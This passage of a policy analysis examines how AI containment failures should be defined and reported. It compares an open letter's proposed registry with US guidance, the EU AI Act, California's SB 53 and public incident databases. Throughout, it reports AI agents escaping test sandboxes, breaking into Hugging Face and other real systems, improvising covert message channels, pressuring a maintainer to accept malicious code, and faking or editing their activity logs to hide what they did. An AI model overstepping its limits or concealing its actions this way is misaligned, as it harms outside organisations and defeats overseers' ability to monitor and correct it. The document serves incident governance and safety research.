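The incidents favour the letter's answer, because the damage depended partly on the model. After the same kind of engineering mistake, Claude Opus 4.7 carried on, while Gemini, according to Google, stopped once it found that its target was real. AISI also wrote in December that alignment is not solved and that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended.

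The less an organisation can restrict an agent, the more it relies on the agent's behaviour. A tester who distrusts a model can disconnect it, but a company selling an agent that works on the web has to allow it some network access. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was researching medical spending, not taking a hacking test, so a badly configured test could not have caused the break-in.

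The two views lead to different standards:

| Part of the standard | If the incidents were only engineering failures | If the models' behaviour also contributed |
|---|---|---|
| What an assessor approves | An environment | A particular model in a particular environment |
| Network access | Connections match the written plan | Access also depends on evidence about the model's behaviour |
| Monitoring | Unusual traffic and changes to systems | The model's actions and written reasoning as well |
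| Testing | Whether the model can get out | Also how often it oversteps when it has the chance |
| Arrival of a new model | Retest if it is better at breaking out | Retest in every case |
| Restart after a failure | Find and repair the fault | Also investigate why the model acted as it did |

The engineering version is shorter, and a standards body could write most of it now. Its weakness is that it treats a new model as safe in an old sandbox unless the model's skills have improved. In September, AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than the company's earlier models. A sandbox that was adequate for one of those models might not be adequate for Astra, even if Astra were no better at breaking out.

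The behavioural version would be harder to meet. AISI resumed most of its tests around the start of October, but its investigation of why Mythos 5 had attacked a software project did not appear until 23 October. If developers had to fully explain a model's behaviour before restarting, work could stop for months, and they might never succeed. A more practical rule would require them to investigate, publish how often the model oversteps in simulations like AISI's, and limit its access while the cause remains unclear.

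## Which events would have to be reported?

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* calls for organisations to report "security incidents involving containment failure" to the proposed body, but defines neither "security incident" nor "containment failure". The scope is also inconsistent, because the preceding recommendation is for the body to "record and track containment failures", with no mention of security incidents. A model that left its sandbox and did no damage might therefore belong in the registry without anyone having to report it.

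Depending on how a reportable incident is defined, the registry could receive almost no reports or too many to handle. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audits 22 published incidents in which an AI agent acted, or tried to act, outside the scope its operator allowed. Twelve happened in evaluations, six in internal tests and three in training or evaluation environments that reached public services. A registry limited to AI in ordinary use would have included only one of the 22, an agent's deletion of a production database in July 2025.

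Limiting the registry to events that caused harm would also exclude many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that most policy definitions of an AI incident require actual harm, while some broader ones include events that could have caused it. AISI found no harm from its July incident, so a registry with this requirement would have left it out.

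### The US definition

In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA offer a more precise term, "SI control incident", for an event in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures must serve to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight, and the policies can be explicit or implicit. The event can happen during development, evaluation or use, and need not affect anyone outside the organisation.

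An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The agencies' definition therefore excludes cases where an agent breaks out of its sandbox after reading instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, a technique called prompt injection. It also excludes the behaviour of a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. These exclusions make sense for studying what agents do of their own accord, but the sandbox has failed whether or not someone directed the agent, and the letter doesn't exclude such cases. The proposed body should probably record both kinds of breakout and note who, if anyone, directed the agent.

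The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's computers causes both. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment may cause only a control incident, and a thief who steals files from an AI developer causes only a cybersecurity incident.

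A press release from NSA (2026) describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The guidance itself does not require real-world impacts, and it refers to the operator's limits rather than the user's intent. A developer relying on the press release could conclude that a breakout confined to its own network did not count.

### Four test cases

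| Event | Letter's wording | US definition |
|---|---|---|
| A model breaks out of its sandbox and into another organisation | Counts | Control incident |
| A tester's mistake connects a model to the internet, and the model breaks into a real company | Probably counts | Control incident, though a developer could dispute some cases |
| A model misuses internet access that AISI gave it on purpose | Unclear | Control incident |
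| A model breaks out of its sandbox, but staff stop it inside the company | A containment failure, but perhaps not a security incident | Control incident |

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is the easiest case. OpenAI had told its models to hack, but only within the test. Bouke quotes an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that the agents "knew hacking Hugging Face was out of scope". That finding is evidence against the argument a company in OpenAI's position might make, that its models were following instructions.

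It is harder to say when OpenAI should have reported. In May, its agents used an internal service as a message board, which was arguably already a control incident. Later that month, they accessed the internet without authorisation, which was also a containment failure, so a report could have been due more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

When a tester leaves a connection open, the duty to report depends on whether "containment" means the barrier or the limit. If it means the barrier, nothing failed, because there was no barrier in the model's way. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) argues that it means the limit, a rule that the whole system must enforce continuously, even when a configuration error opens a route. The scientists seem to agree, since they write of models that bypassed "insufficiently sandboxed environments". Usage is still unsettled.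 In *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*, Horne (2026) reported that Anthropic regarded its own case as a containment failure, "unlike" OpenAI's breakout.

The US agencies list the exploitation of a misconfiguration caused by human error as an example of a control incident. Claude Opus 4.7's case clearly qualifies, because the model continued after identifying its target as real. Google's cases are better read as incidents too, but of lower severity. Gemini broke the testers' implicit rule that only simulated companies were fair targets, although Google could argue that the model was following instructions while it took the target to be part of the test.

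The AISI incident shows the weakness of the letter's wording. AISI wrote that this was "not a case of a model escaping", since it had allowed internet access. It also had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people into helping an attack), so it could say that no containment had failed. But the scientists want to learn from cases where somebody misjudged how much freedom a model could safely have, and AISI admits that it did. It had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. The US definition covers the case more clearly because it counts implicit limits, and AISI itself considered the actions outside the test's scope.

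In the fourth case, an agent leaves its sandbox and moves through the developer's internal network until security staff cut it off. The letter mentions only incidents that affected outside organisations, so the developer might say that no security incident had occurred. NIST's general definition of a cybersecurity incident would not support that argument, because it includes violations of security policy. Under the US definition, this is a control incident rather than a near miss, because the agent compromised a control.

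If the sandbox had held, the attempt would have been a near miss at most, and the letter's wording would not have covered it. A single run can include both a failed attempt and a successful one. Bouke describes an OpenAI run from 8 May in which an agent whose task was blocked tried to get round the block through one channel and failed, then wrote data through another that nobody had closed.

### Severity

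The US definition would suit the registry better than the letter's wording, but "significant" is open to interpretation. The agencies advise each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and leave common scores to future work. Until common scores exist, two developers could score the same event differently, and one of them might decide not to report it.

Some reporting threshold is necessary. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure of about 1,000 moderate-severity escalations in five months of monitoring. An escalation is not necessarily a control incident, but if OpenAI had to report each one, it would file six or seven reports a day.

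Existing scales mostly measure harm. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories, such as physical injury and financial loss, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. A language model assigns the levels from public reports. AISI's incident would probably rate as negligible in most categories, even though an agent tried to deceive real people. According to AISI, the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people's vigilance.

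The registry would need separate scores for harm and for the agent's behaviour, including whether it recognised a limit, carried on anyway or tried to hide what it had done. Opus 4.7 and Gemini might then receive similar scores for harm but very different ones for behaviour. Researchers could also see whether a model's behaviour was getting worse before anyone suffered serious harm.

Another approach avoids the word "significant". *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the developer's documented argument that its system does not threaten national security. Applied to containment, this would mean that if a developer had claimed a test was offline, an open connection would be reportable as soon as somebody found it, even if no model had used it. The drawback is that developers could have less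 to report simply because they had claimed less. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that presents the proposal in its *All Governances Papers*, warns there that narrow definitions miss threats and wide ones create needless work. A complicated definition also causes delay, because people take longer to decide whether an event qualifies.

### Near misses and blocked attempts

The case for recording near misses is partly mathematical. Bouke writes the chance that an agent escapes on a given attempt as

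*e* = *a* × *b*

where *a* is the chance that the agent tries something outside its scope, and *b* is the chance that the environment lets that action take effect. Training mainly lowers *a*, and a stronger sandbox mainly lowers *b*. A registry of successful escapes cannot separate the two, so researchers would not know whether to blame the model or the sandbox.

A registry that omitted blocked attempts could mislead readers about which models behave better. Bouke cites two experiments that illustrate the problem. In one, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In the other, a model attempted them in 92% of runs (23 of 25) and succeeded in 12% (three). Judged by successes alone, the second model would seem better behaved, though it tried more often. The experiments used different tasks, so their results do not rank the models.

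*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that banking and aviation already use near misses, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses AI incident reporting partly by whether it explicitly covers them. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses. They also note that a wider duty to report means more work for the organisations that file reports and the authorities that read them.

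Reporting could take considerable work because the US definition of a near miss is broad. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and each might count as a near miss. The registry could instead require one report per fault, with the number of runs it affected. Developers could report routine blocked attempts as monthly totals for each model, and file individual reports only for those that revealed a new way out of containment.

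The same rule would help with counting incidents. Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether repeated failures count as one incident or many. According to Bouke, about 700 agents took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. AISI counted 19 actions but described them as a few connected behaviours. Filing one report per underlying cause, and listing the numbers of agents, runs and actions in it, would stop large tests from dominating the statistics.

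### Who reports, and how soon?

Several organisations can be involved in one incident. In AISI's test, the tester, the developers and the victims were different organisations, and Irregular's test environment produced incidents at more than one lab, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*. The letter does not specify which organisation must report, and NIST lists clarifying responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

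The organisation running the agent should report first, because it can stop the run and usually has the logs. The developer should then add what it knows about the model. In Irregular's tests, that would have meant one report from Irregular on the open connection and a linked report from each developer. Irregular's report would have put the fault on record for every customer, but a testing company has a commercial reason not to disclose its own mistake. Developers therefore need their own duty to report, whether or not the tester has done so.

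Victims should be able to report incidents but should not be required to, because some never notice a break-in. Others, like Hugging Face, notice but cannot tell whose agent attacked them, so the registry would need a way to match a victim's report with the developer's later one.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes notifying a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Few organisations can explain an incident that quickly, so Sidhu and colleagues propose separate initial, follow-up and final reports, linked by a common number. The initial report would give only basic facts and suspected causes, and the reporter would mark dates as known, estimated or unknown.

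In the Medicare case, a 24-hour rule would have made OpenAI notify the Australian agency about four weeks earlier. It could not have made OpenAI notice the breach sooner.

The rule would also need to define "discovery", because staff may see signs of trouble that do not reach senior managers, as happened at OpenAI. If the reporting period starts only when senior managers learn of an incident, poor internal communication delays the deadline. The period should start when any employee or contractor has good reason to suspect an incident.

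### The facts researchers need

Public incident databases contain little of what an investigator needs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies three kinds of missing information: logs of the agent's activity, details of the system, and information about the tools the agent used. Logs may contain trade secrets or personal data, so the proposed body would have to keep some of them confidential.

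The reporting form by Sidhu and colleagues is a good starting point. It separates what a system did from why it did it, which discourages reporters from guessing at causes too early. But its options for describing use and harm suit AI products better than hacking tests. It also doesn't list tester as a reporter role, so Irregular and Hugging Face might both have ticked "third party".

Bouke's shorter list fits this year's incidents better:

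- **Whether the agent could have finished the task within its limits.** Nine of the 22 incident reports leave this unclear. AISI found that a faulty prompt had made some agents believe there was no permitted solution, although others overstepped even with the instructions they needed.
- **Whether the agent had a way to stop, and whether it used it.** Only one report covers this. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration defeated the command, and it tried to give up seven more times.
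- **How the action got past the boundary.** Bouke's categories include open internet access, exposed credentials, and a target that shared its name with a real system.
- **How many agents took part, and how they communicated.** Seven of the incidents involved several agents, and in each they improvised a shared channel.
- **When the event happened, when somebody detected it and when the public learned of it.** Most reports of incidents in evaluations omit the detection date.

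The boundary category needs more detail than Bouke gives it. Bouke counts open internet access in 19 of the 22 incidents and describes it as access from environments "meant to be isolated". AISI's incident is one of the 19, although AISI had opened the connection deliberately. An organization that finds an unintended connection needs to check its configuration, while AISI had to reconsider its decision to allow access. An incident report should therefore state whether anyone had approved the connection.

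Researchers can learn a lot from such facts when developers publish them. OpenAI disclosed that the 198 ExploitGym tasks its models had never solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. The other 700 tasks made up the remaining 7%. From this Bouke calculated that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as one that a model had solved:

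(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

This gives testers a good reason to check that a task is solvable before running it, though it does not prove that impossible tasks cause agents to break rules.

A report also needs to include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. The numbers are small and come from one unusual test, but readers can use them to compare how often each model overstepped, which they can't do from the count of 19 actions alone.

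### Incidents that nobody notices

Even with a perfect definition of a reportable event, people can report only the events they detect. Anthropic's July search missed a set of test runs that also had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found those runs in August while gathering records for METR, and the runs included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

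Automated monitoring alone will not close this gap. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Agents may also hide what they have done. When somebody publicly challenged the malicious code in AISI's incident, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Bouke points out that concealment makes attempts and escapes look rarer than they are.

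A simple count of reports would favour developers who monitor badly. To make the counts comparable, the proposed body would have to ask each developer how many runs it had searched, how it had searched them and what share of its tests had live monitoring. The body should collect this information even from developers who found no incidents.

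## What must AI developers already report, and what do public databases record?

Several laws require companies to tell a government about serious AI or cyber incidents, but most apply only after someone has been seriously harmed or a company's own services have been impaired. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of these laws because its dates are well documented. In the United States, OpenAI probably had no legal duty to report it. In the European Union, whether OpenAI had to report it depends on how one reads the AI Act, and on a voluntary code that OpenAI signed.

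### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | In force? | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline and recipient | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | A "serious incident", defined by harm | "Without undue delay", to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing automatically | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
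| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary, since 2025 | Companies that signed it | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, to the same authorities | Nothing automatically | None of its own |
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
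| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | The same definition as California's | 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual report by that office | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU, NIS2 directive | Since October 2024, through national laws | Medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | An incident with a significant impact on their own services | Warning in 24 hours, report in 72 hours, final report in a month, to a national authority or response team | Only what an authority decides to release | For the most important organisations, at least €10 million or 2% of turnover |
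| US, CIRCIA | Passed in 2022, but the duty starts only when a final rule from CISA takes effect | Organisations in critical infrastructure | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours, to CISA | Anonymised statistics | No fixed fine; subpoena, then court action |

The state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that amount. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which defines a critical safety incident the same way as the California and New York laws.

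*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, points out that the US government does not require companies to report on models they use internally, or on incidents involving those models.

### California's threshold

SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. Two cover death or injury, caused either by the theft or alteration of model weights or by a loss of control over a model. The third covers harm from a catastrophe, which a California Assembly committee's analysis describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

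That leaves deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, work through its three conditions and conclude that the breach might meet any one of them but may not meet them all:

- **The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring.** When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody had said publicly whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR has since found that they faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. This condition now looks much easier to meet.
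- **It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.** KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the whole test as excluded, which goes too far. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking against simulated targets, and the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception.
- **The behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to satisfy, because a break-in with limited costs is a long way from mass injury. But the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, if the resulting harm could be large enough. OpenAI's models did both on a small scale.

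A developer could therefore have made a respectable case for reporting, but on 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". METR's report, which gave the public the best evidence of deception, came out in late August. The office might well have reached the same answer afterwards, given the third condition, but the order of events shows a flaw in the definition. Before it owes the state a report, a developer has to decide whether its model was deceptive and what that implies about catastrophe, which an investigation would normally determine later.

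If the breach had qualified, OpenAI's report would have been due by 4 August, because its staff connected their alarm to Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI published its account on 21 July, two weeks before that deadline.

The report itself could have contained very little detail. The statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The form has no required field for how the model got out, when staff noticed, or whether the developer has told the victims.

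The public would not have read the report either. Developers file confidentially through a portal that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to, and the text in LegiScan's *CA SB53* exempts the reports from the state's public records law. The annual summary will be anonymized. Members of the public can file through the same portal, so an outside researcher who finds traces of an agent can report them there.

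Confidentiality also makes it hard to tell whether the law is working. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. An outsider who hears of no reports cannot know whether developers had no qualifying incidents or failed to report them.

### A threshold that lawmakers chose

California's legislators narrowed the definition with a late amendment that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to a September 2025 committee analysis hosted by California Compute (2025). The analysis also lists a late amendment that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

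Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the attack would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He is probably right. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a model acting on its own or a critical failure of controls, even if nobody was injured. But the event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could have raised much the same argument about how much one break-in increases the risk of a catastrophe.

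OpenAI also wants SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and in August it asked California to extend the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. Developers would have to watch for behaviour that could let a model breach another organisation's defences and expose its confidential data. That description fits the Hugging Face attack well. It would leave out most of what happened in AISI's test, where an agent tried to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code and no confidential information was at stake. It would also leave out an escape that staff stopped inside the developer's own network.

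In September, Newsom used *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) to ask officials how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition. The governor's office announced the resulting recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include broader incident reporting but are not law.

From January, New York's RAISE Act will shorten the reporting deadline but keep the same threshold. If it had been in force in July and the breach had qualified, OpenAI's report would have been due around 23 July. States have been copying California's framework, as the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, notes in *Trust but Verify* (2026), so they have copied this definition too. The paper still describes SB 53 as a critical first step, and calls for California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

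### Is the AI Act sufficient?

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters on 9 October that the AI Act was sufficient to address risks from rogue AI systems, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*. It is hard to accept that the Act's reporting requirements are sufficient.

The main objection, which Küsters raises in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, is that an internal test of an unreleased model probably falls outside the reporting regime. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model is put on the market, and the reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models already on the market. Küsters calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

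There are two good replies to this. First, OpenAI used the term "pre-release" only for the more capable of the two models behind the attack, which implies that the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already out. If Sol was on the European market, the exemption for activity before release would not cover its part in the attack. Second, under Recital 115 in the Act's preamble, a provider should report if "the development or use" of a model causes a serious incident. A recital cannot override an article, but a regulator can use it to interpret one.

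Even on the reading most favourable to Virkkunen, the incident still has to be serious. The Act's definition covers:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Damage to Hugging Face would have to count as serious harm to property, or the company would have to have lost data in a way that infringed somebody's rights. OpenAI could dispute both claims. Google could more easily dispute similar claims about its Gemini model, since it says the model did no harm to the three companies it entered.

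The Code of Practice is much clearer. The Commission published it in 2025 as a way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. It commits them to reporting serious incidents throughout a model's life. They must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days of learning that their model was involved, which for OpenAI would have meant by 25 July. The initial report can be brief, but the company must then send updates and a final report with a root cause analysis. The Code also mentions data on near misses.

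So OpenAI had probably promised to tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but it is unclear whether these included the AI Office. Even if OpenAI had not told the AI Office, the Commission could not have fined it in July, because its power to fine providers of general-purpose models started on 2 August. The Commission could fine OpenAI now, but only for breaking the Act. In such a case, a broken promise under the Code would be evidence, and OpenAI's defence would be Küsters's objection.

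A company can also decline to sign. Meta refused in 2025, so only the Act's looser wording applies to its break-in.

Virkkunen's statement was about risks in general, and the Act does let the AI Office demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw one. But the Office needs to know about an incident before it can use these powers. Küsters suggests that the Commission clarify how providers should report incidents in tests before release, either through the Code or through guidance on Article 55. This fairly small change would make Virkkunen's claim much easier to defend, but the public would still have no right to see the reports.

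### Laws on cyberattacks

NIS2 and CIRCIA apply mainly to the victim. NIS2 requires an organisation to report incidents that significantly affect its services. Hugging Face hosts models and data for customers, so it could qualify as a cloud provider. If it does, EU rules count an incident as significant when a suspected malicious action compromises data connected with the service, and Hugging Face would have had to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the intrusion. Its exact duties would depend on which country supervises it, since NIS2 takes effect through national laws and several governments were late in passing theirs.

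CIRCIA would work similarly in the United States. Hugging Face might be covered as a large enough technology company, and would then have 72 hours to report to CISA. The Act imposes no duty on anyone until CISA issues a final rule, and CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for doing so.

Neither law would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack, even though its models moved through its own research network without permission, which most security teams would call a breach. Both laws require a company to report damage to its own services or operations, and the attack's main victim was another company.

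Hugging Face could describe the intrusion but couldn't identify the intruder. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it told law enforcement anyway. OpenAI could identify the intruder from 20 July, but no cyber law clearly required it to do so. Data-breach laws have the same limitation. California requires a hacked company to disclose the loss of people's data, but has no equivalent requirement for a company whose model did the hacking.

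### Voluntary practices in the United States

The guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October is voluntary. Its last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. The agencies also advise organisations to practise reporting in drills and to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them.

That last piece of advice would have helped Hugging Face, which could have asked each developer whether the agent was theirs. Potential victims also need a working channel, as OpenAI's overlooked email about Medicare showed, but the agencies wrote their guidance mainly for organisations that train and test agents.

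For the attack on Hugging Face, these practices would have led to roughly what OpenAI did voluntarily in late July. They would have made more difference in Google's case, where the public waited about seven weeks.

The next table gives the result for each rule. The dates assume that the clock started on 20 July.

| Rule | Did OpenAI have to report the attack? | Latest date | Would the report have told the public? |
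|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Unclear | No fixed date | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, as a voluntary commitment | 25 July | No |
| California, SB 53 | No, according to state officials | 4 August, had it qualified | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Not yet in force, and the same threshold | 23 July, had it applied | No |
| NIS2 | Probably not, though Hugging Face may have had to | For Hugging Face, 24 hours after it became aware | Only if an authority chose to |
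| CIRCIA | Probably not, even with a final rule in effect | For Hugging Face, 72 hours, if covered | No |
| US practices 8 to 10 | No, and they date from October | None | Yes, if OpenAI had followed them |

OpenAI made its public statement before every date in the table that could have applied. A stricter deadline would not have led to earlier disclosure in this case unless it had been counted from the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May.

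### What the databases collect

Since official reports stay confidential, anyone outside government who wants to study these incidents depends on public databases, and those depend mostly on journalists.

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone. A submission is usually a link to a news article. Editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one, so a single entry can include many articles. Its entry on the Hugging Face attack includes reports from The Guardian, Reuters and Wired. The first report is about one startup, and a Reuters report of 28 July adds a customer of Modal Labs, a New York technology company. The entry provides a good history of what the public knew, but it can contain little that the press did not have.

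The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Software collects news stories from around the world, and AI models group and summarise them, then sort them into incidents, which led to harm, and hazards, which plausibly could have. The OECD warns that the results do not represent its official views.

The OECD's August 2026 entry, *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security*, is a fair example of what this method can and cannot do. It consists of a two-sentence summary, a paragraph explaining the classification, and a set of labels. The labels place the event in the digital security industry, list businesses and the general public as affected, and classify the harm as economic, reputational and public-interest. They help people count AI incidents by industry or type of harm, and no company had to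 cooperate to produce the entry.

The entry contains almost nothing that would help someone improve a sandbox. It omits the dates and causes of the events, who noticed them, and any remedies. It also combines models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot in one record, and describes them all as having "autonomously escaped controlled testing environments". Anthropic's models got out through a connection that people had left open by mistake, and so did Meta's, by Meta's account. A containment researcher would first want to know whether a model broke through a barrier or whether the barrier was missing, and the summary doesn't distinguish between the two.

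The monitor also holds several overlapping records of the same attack:

- OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), from 21 July, reports that no customer data was stolen.
- OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), from 28 July, reports "data exfiltration" and adds four more platforms. Its explanation of the classification identifies the AI system as ChatGPT, a consumer product that did not carry out the attack.
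- OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), from 23 August, followed news of an investigation by the state of Alabama, and brings in Meta and Anthropic again.

The first two accounts of the data may both be right, since an agent can take test answers without taking customers' files. But the number of entries mostly reflects how often a story returned to the news. A researcher who counted entries would count one attack on Hugging Face as at least four incidents, and would find Anthropic's three break-ins merged into someone else's record.

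The monitor's definition of an incident is broader than the law's in one respect. According to its explanation for the August entry, unauthorised access and attempts to cause harm are enough for an incident, even if people contained the attack before it did damage. The Hugging Face attack easily meets that test.

Neither database can include an incident that nobody has made public. Google's break-ins happened in May but didn't become news until September, so a press search would have missed them for about four months. A blocked escape attempt inside a laboratory may never become news.

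### The OECD's common reporting framework

The OECD has also tried to standardise what a report contains. Its common reporting framework, published in February 2025, has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory for anyone using it. The criteria cover the event, the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. The framework draws on the AI Incident Database and the OECD's own incident monitor, AI classification scheme and product recall portal.

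A common form would help with some of the problems described above. If regulators in California and Brussels used the same fields, they could recognise that two reports concerned the same event, and researchers could compare figures between countries. But because the framework has to suit everything from a biased hiring tool to a faulty medical device, it describes harm much better than it describes how a model got through a barrier. The OECD also cannot oblige a company to fill in the form, and a government that adopts the framework still has to decide who reports and when.

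### What the registry would add

The scientists' registry would differ from all of these mainly in what triggers a report. Under the state laws and the AI Act, the main triggers are harm or signs of a coming catastrophe, while the letter's is a failure of containment. This would have made the most difference in late May, when OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission. No outsider was known to have been hurt at that point, and none of the existing rules clearly applied. With a 15-day deadline like California's, a report would have been due around mid-June, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The registry would have this advantage only if the duty to report covered every containment failure, not just "security incidents".

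A registry with a compulsory form could also require developers to answer questions they would rather avoid. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, access to investigate the July incident, but Mission Local reports that it restricted them to an 18-day period beginning on 26 June. The two groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Arnold and Llerena list the questions they think policymakers need answered, including several that this agreement excluded: whether earlier incidents should have alerted the company, how long detection took, and what would change before testing resumed. OpenAI has since answered some of these in its own publications, but a compulsory registry would not depend on a developer choosing to publish.

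Requiring every company to report would also be fairer to those that disclose incidents. After OpenAI published its account of the attack on Hugging Face, California's attorney general and the state of Alabama opened investigations. Google stayed silent about its own cases and avoided scrutiny that summer. Arnold and Llerena warn that a voluntary system draws more attention to cooperative companies than to silent ones. This looks like an example, although the attack on Hugging Face was also more serious than Google's cases.

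They are less strict about speed. They think most events of this kind do not need an urgent report, and that where a deadline would interfere with repairs, a simple notice could come first and the details later. That is reasonable for the victim of a finished attack, but less so when other developers use the same contractor, as with Irregular's open connection, because each of them may still be running tests with the same fault. The first notice should therefore go out quickly and name any shared supplier.

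Sharing information across borders would be the hardest addition. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the EU to exchange confidential information with countries that have signed suitable agreements, but Arnold and Llerena note that some American states restrict what they may pass on from developers' assessments of their internal models. Such rules would apply whenever an international registry asked a national authority for a file. It would be simpler for developers to send their reports directly to the registry, on the same form they give their governments. They would write each report only once, and the registry would not have to wait for every legislature to amend its secrecy laws. But developers would need a reason to send the reports, and at present only governments can make reporting mandatory.

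## How do aviation, nuclear power and software security handle standards and incident reports?

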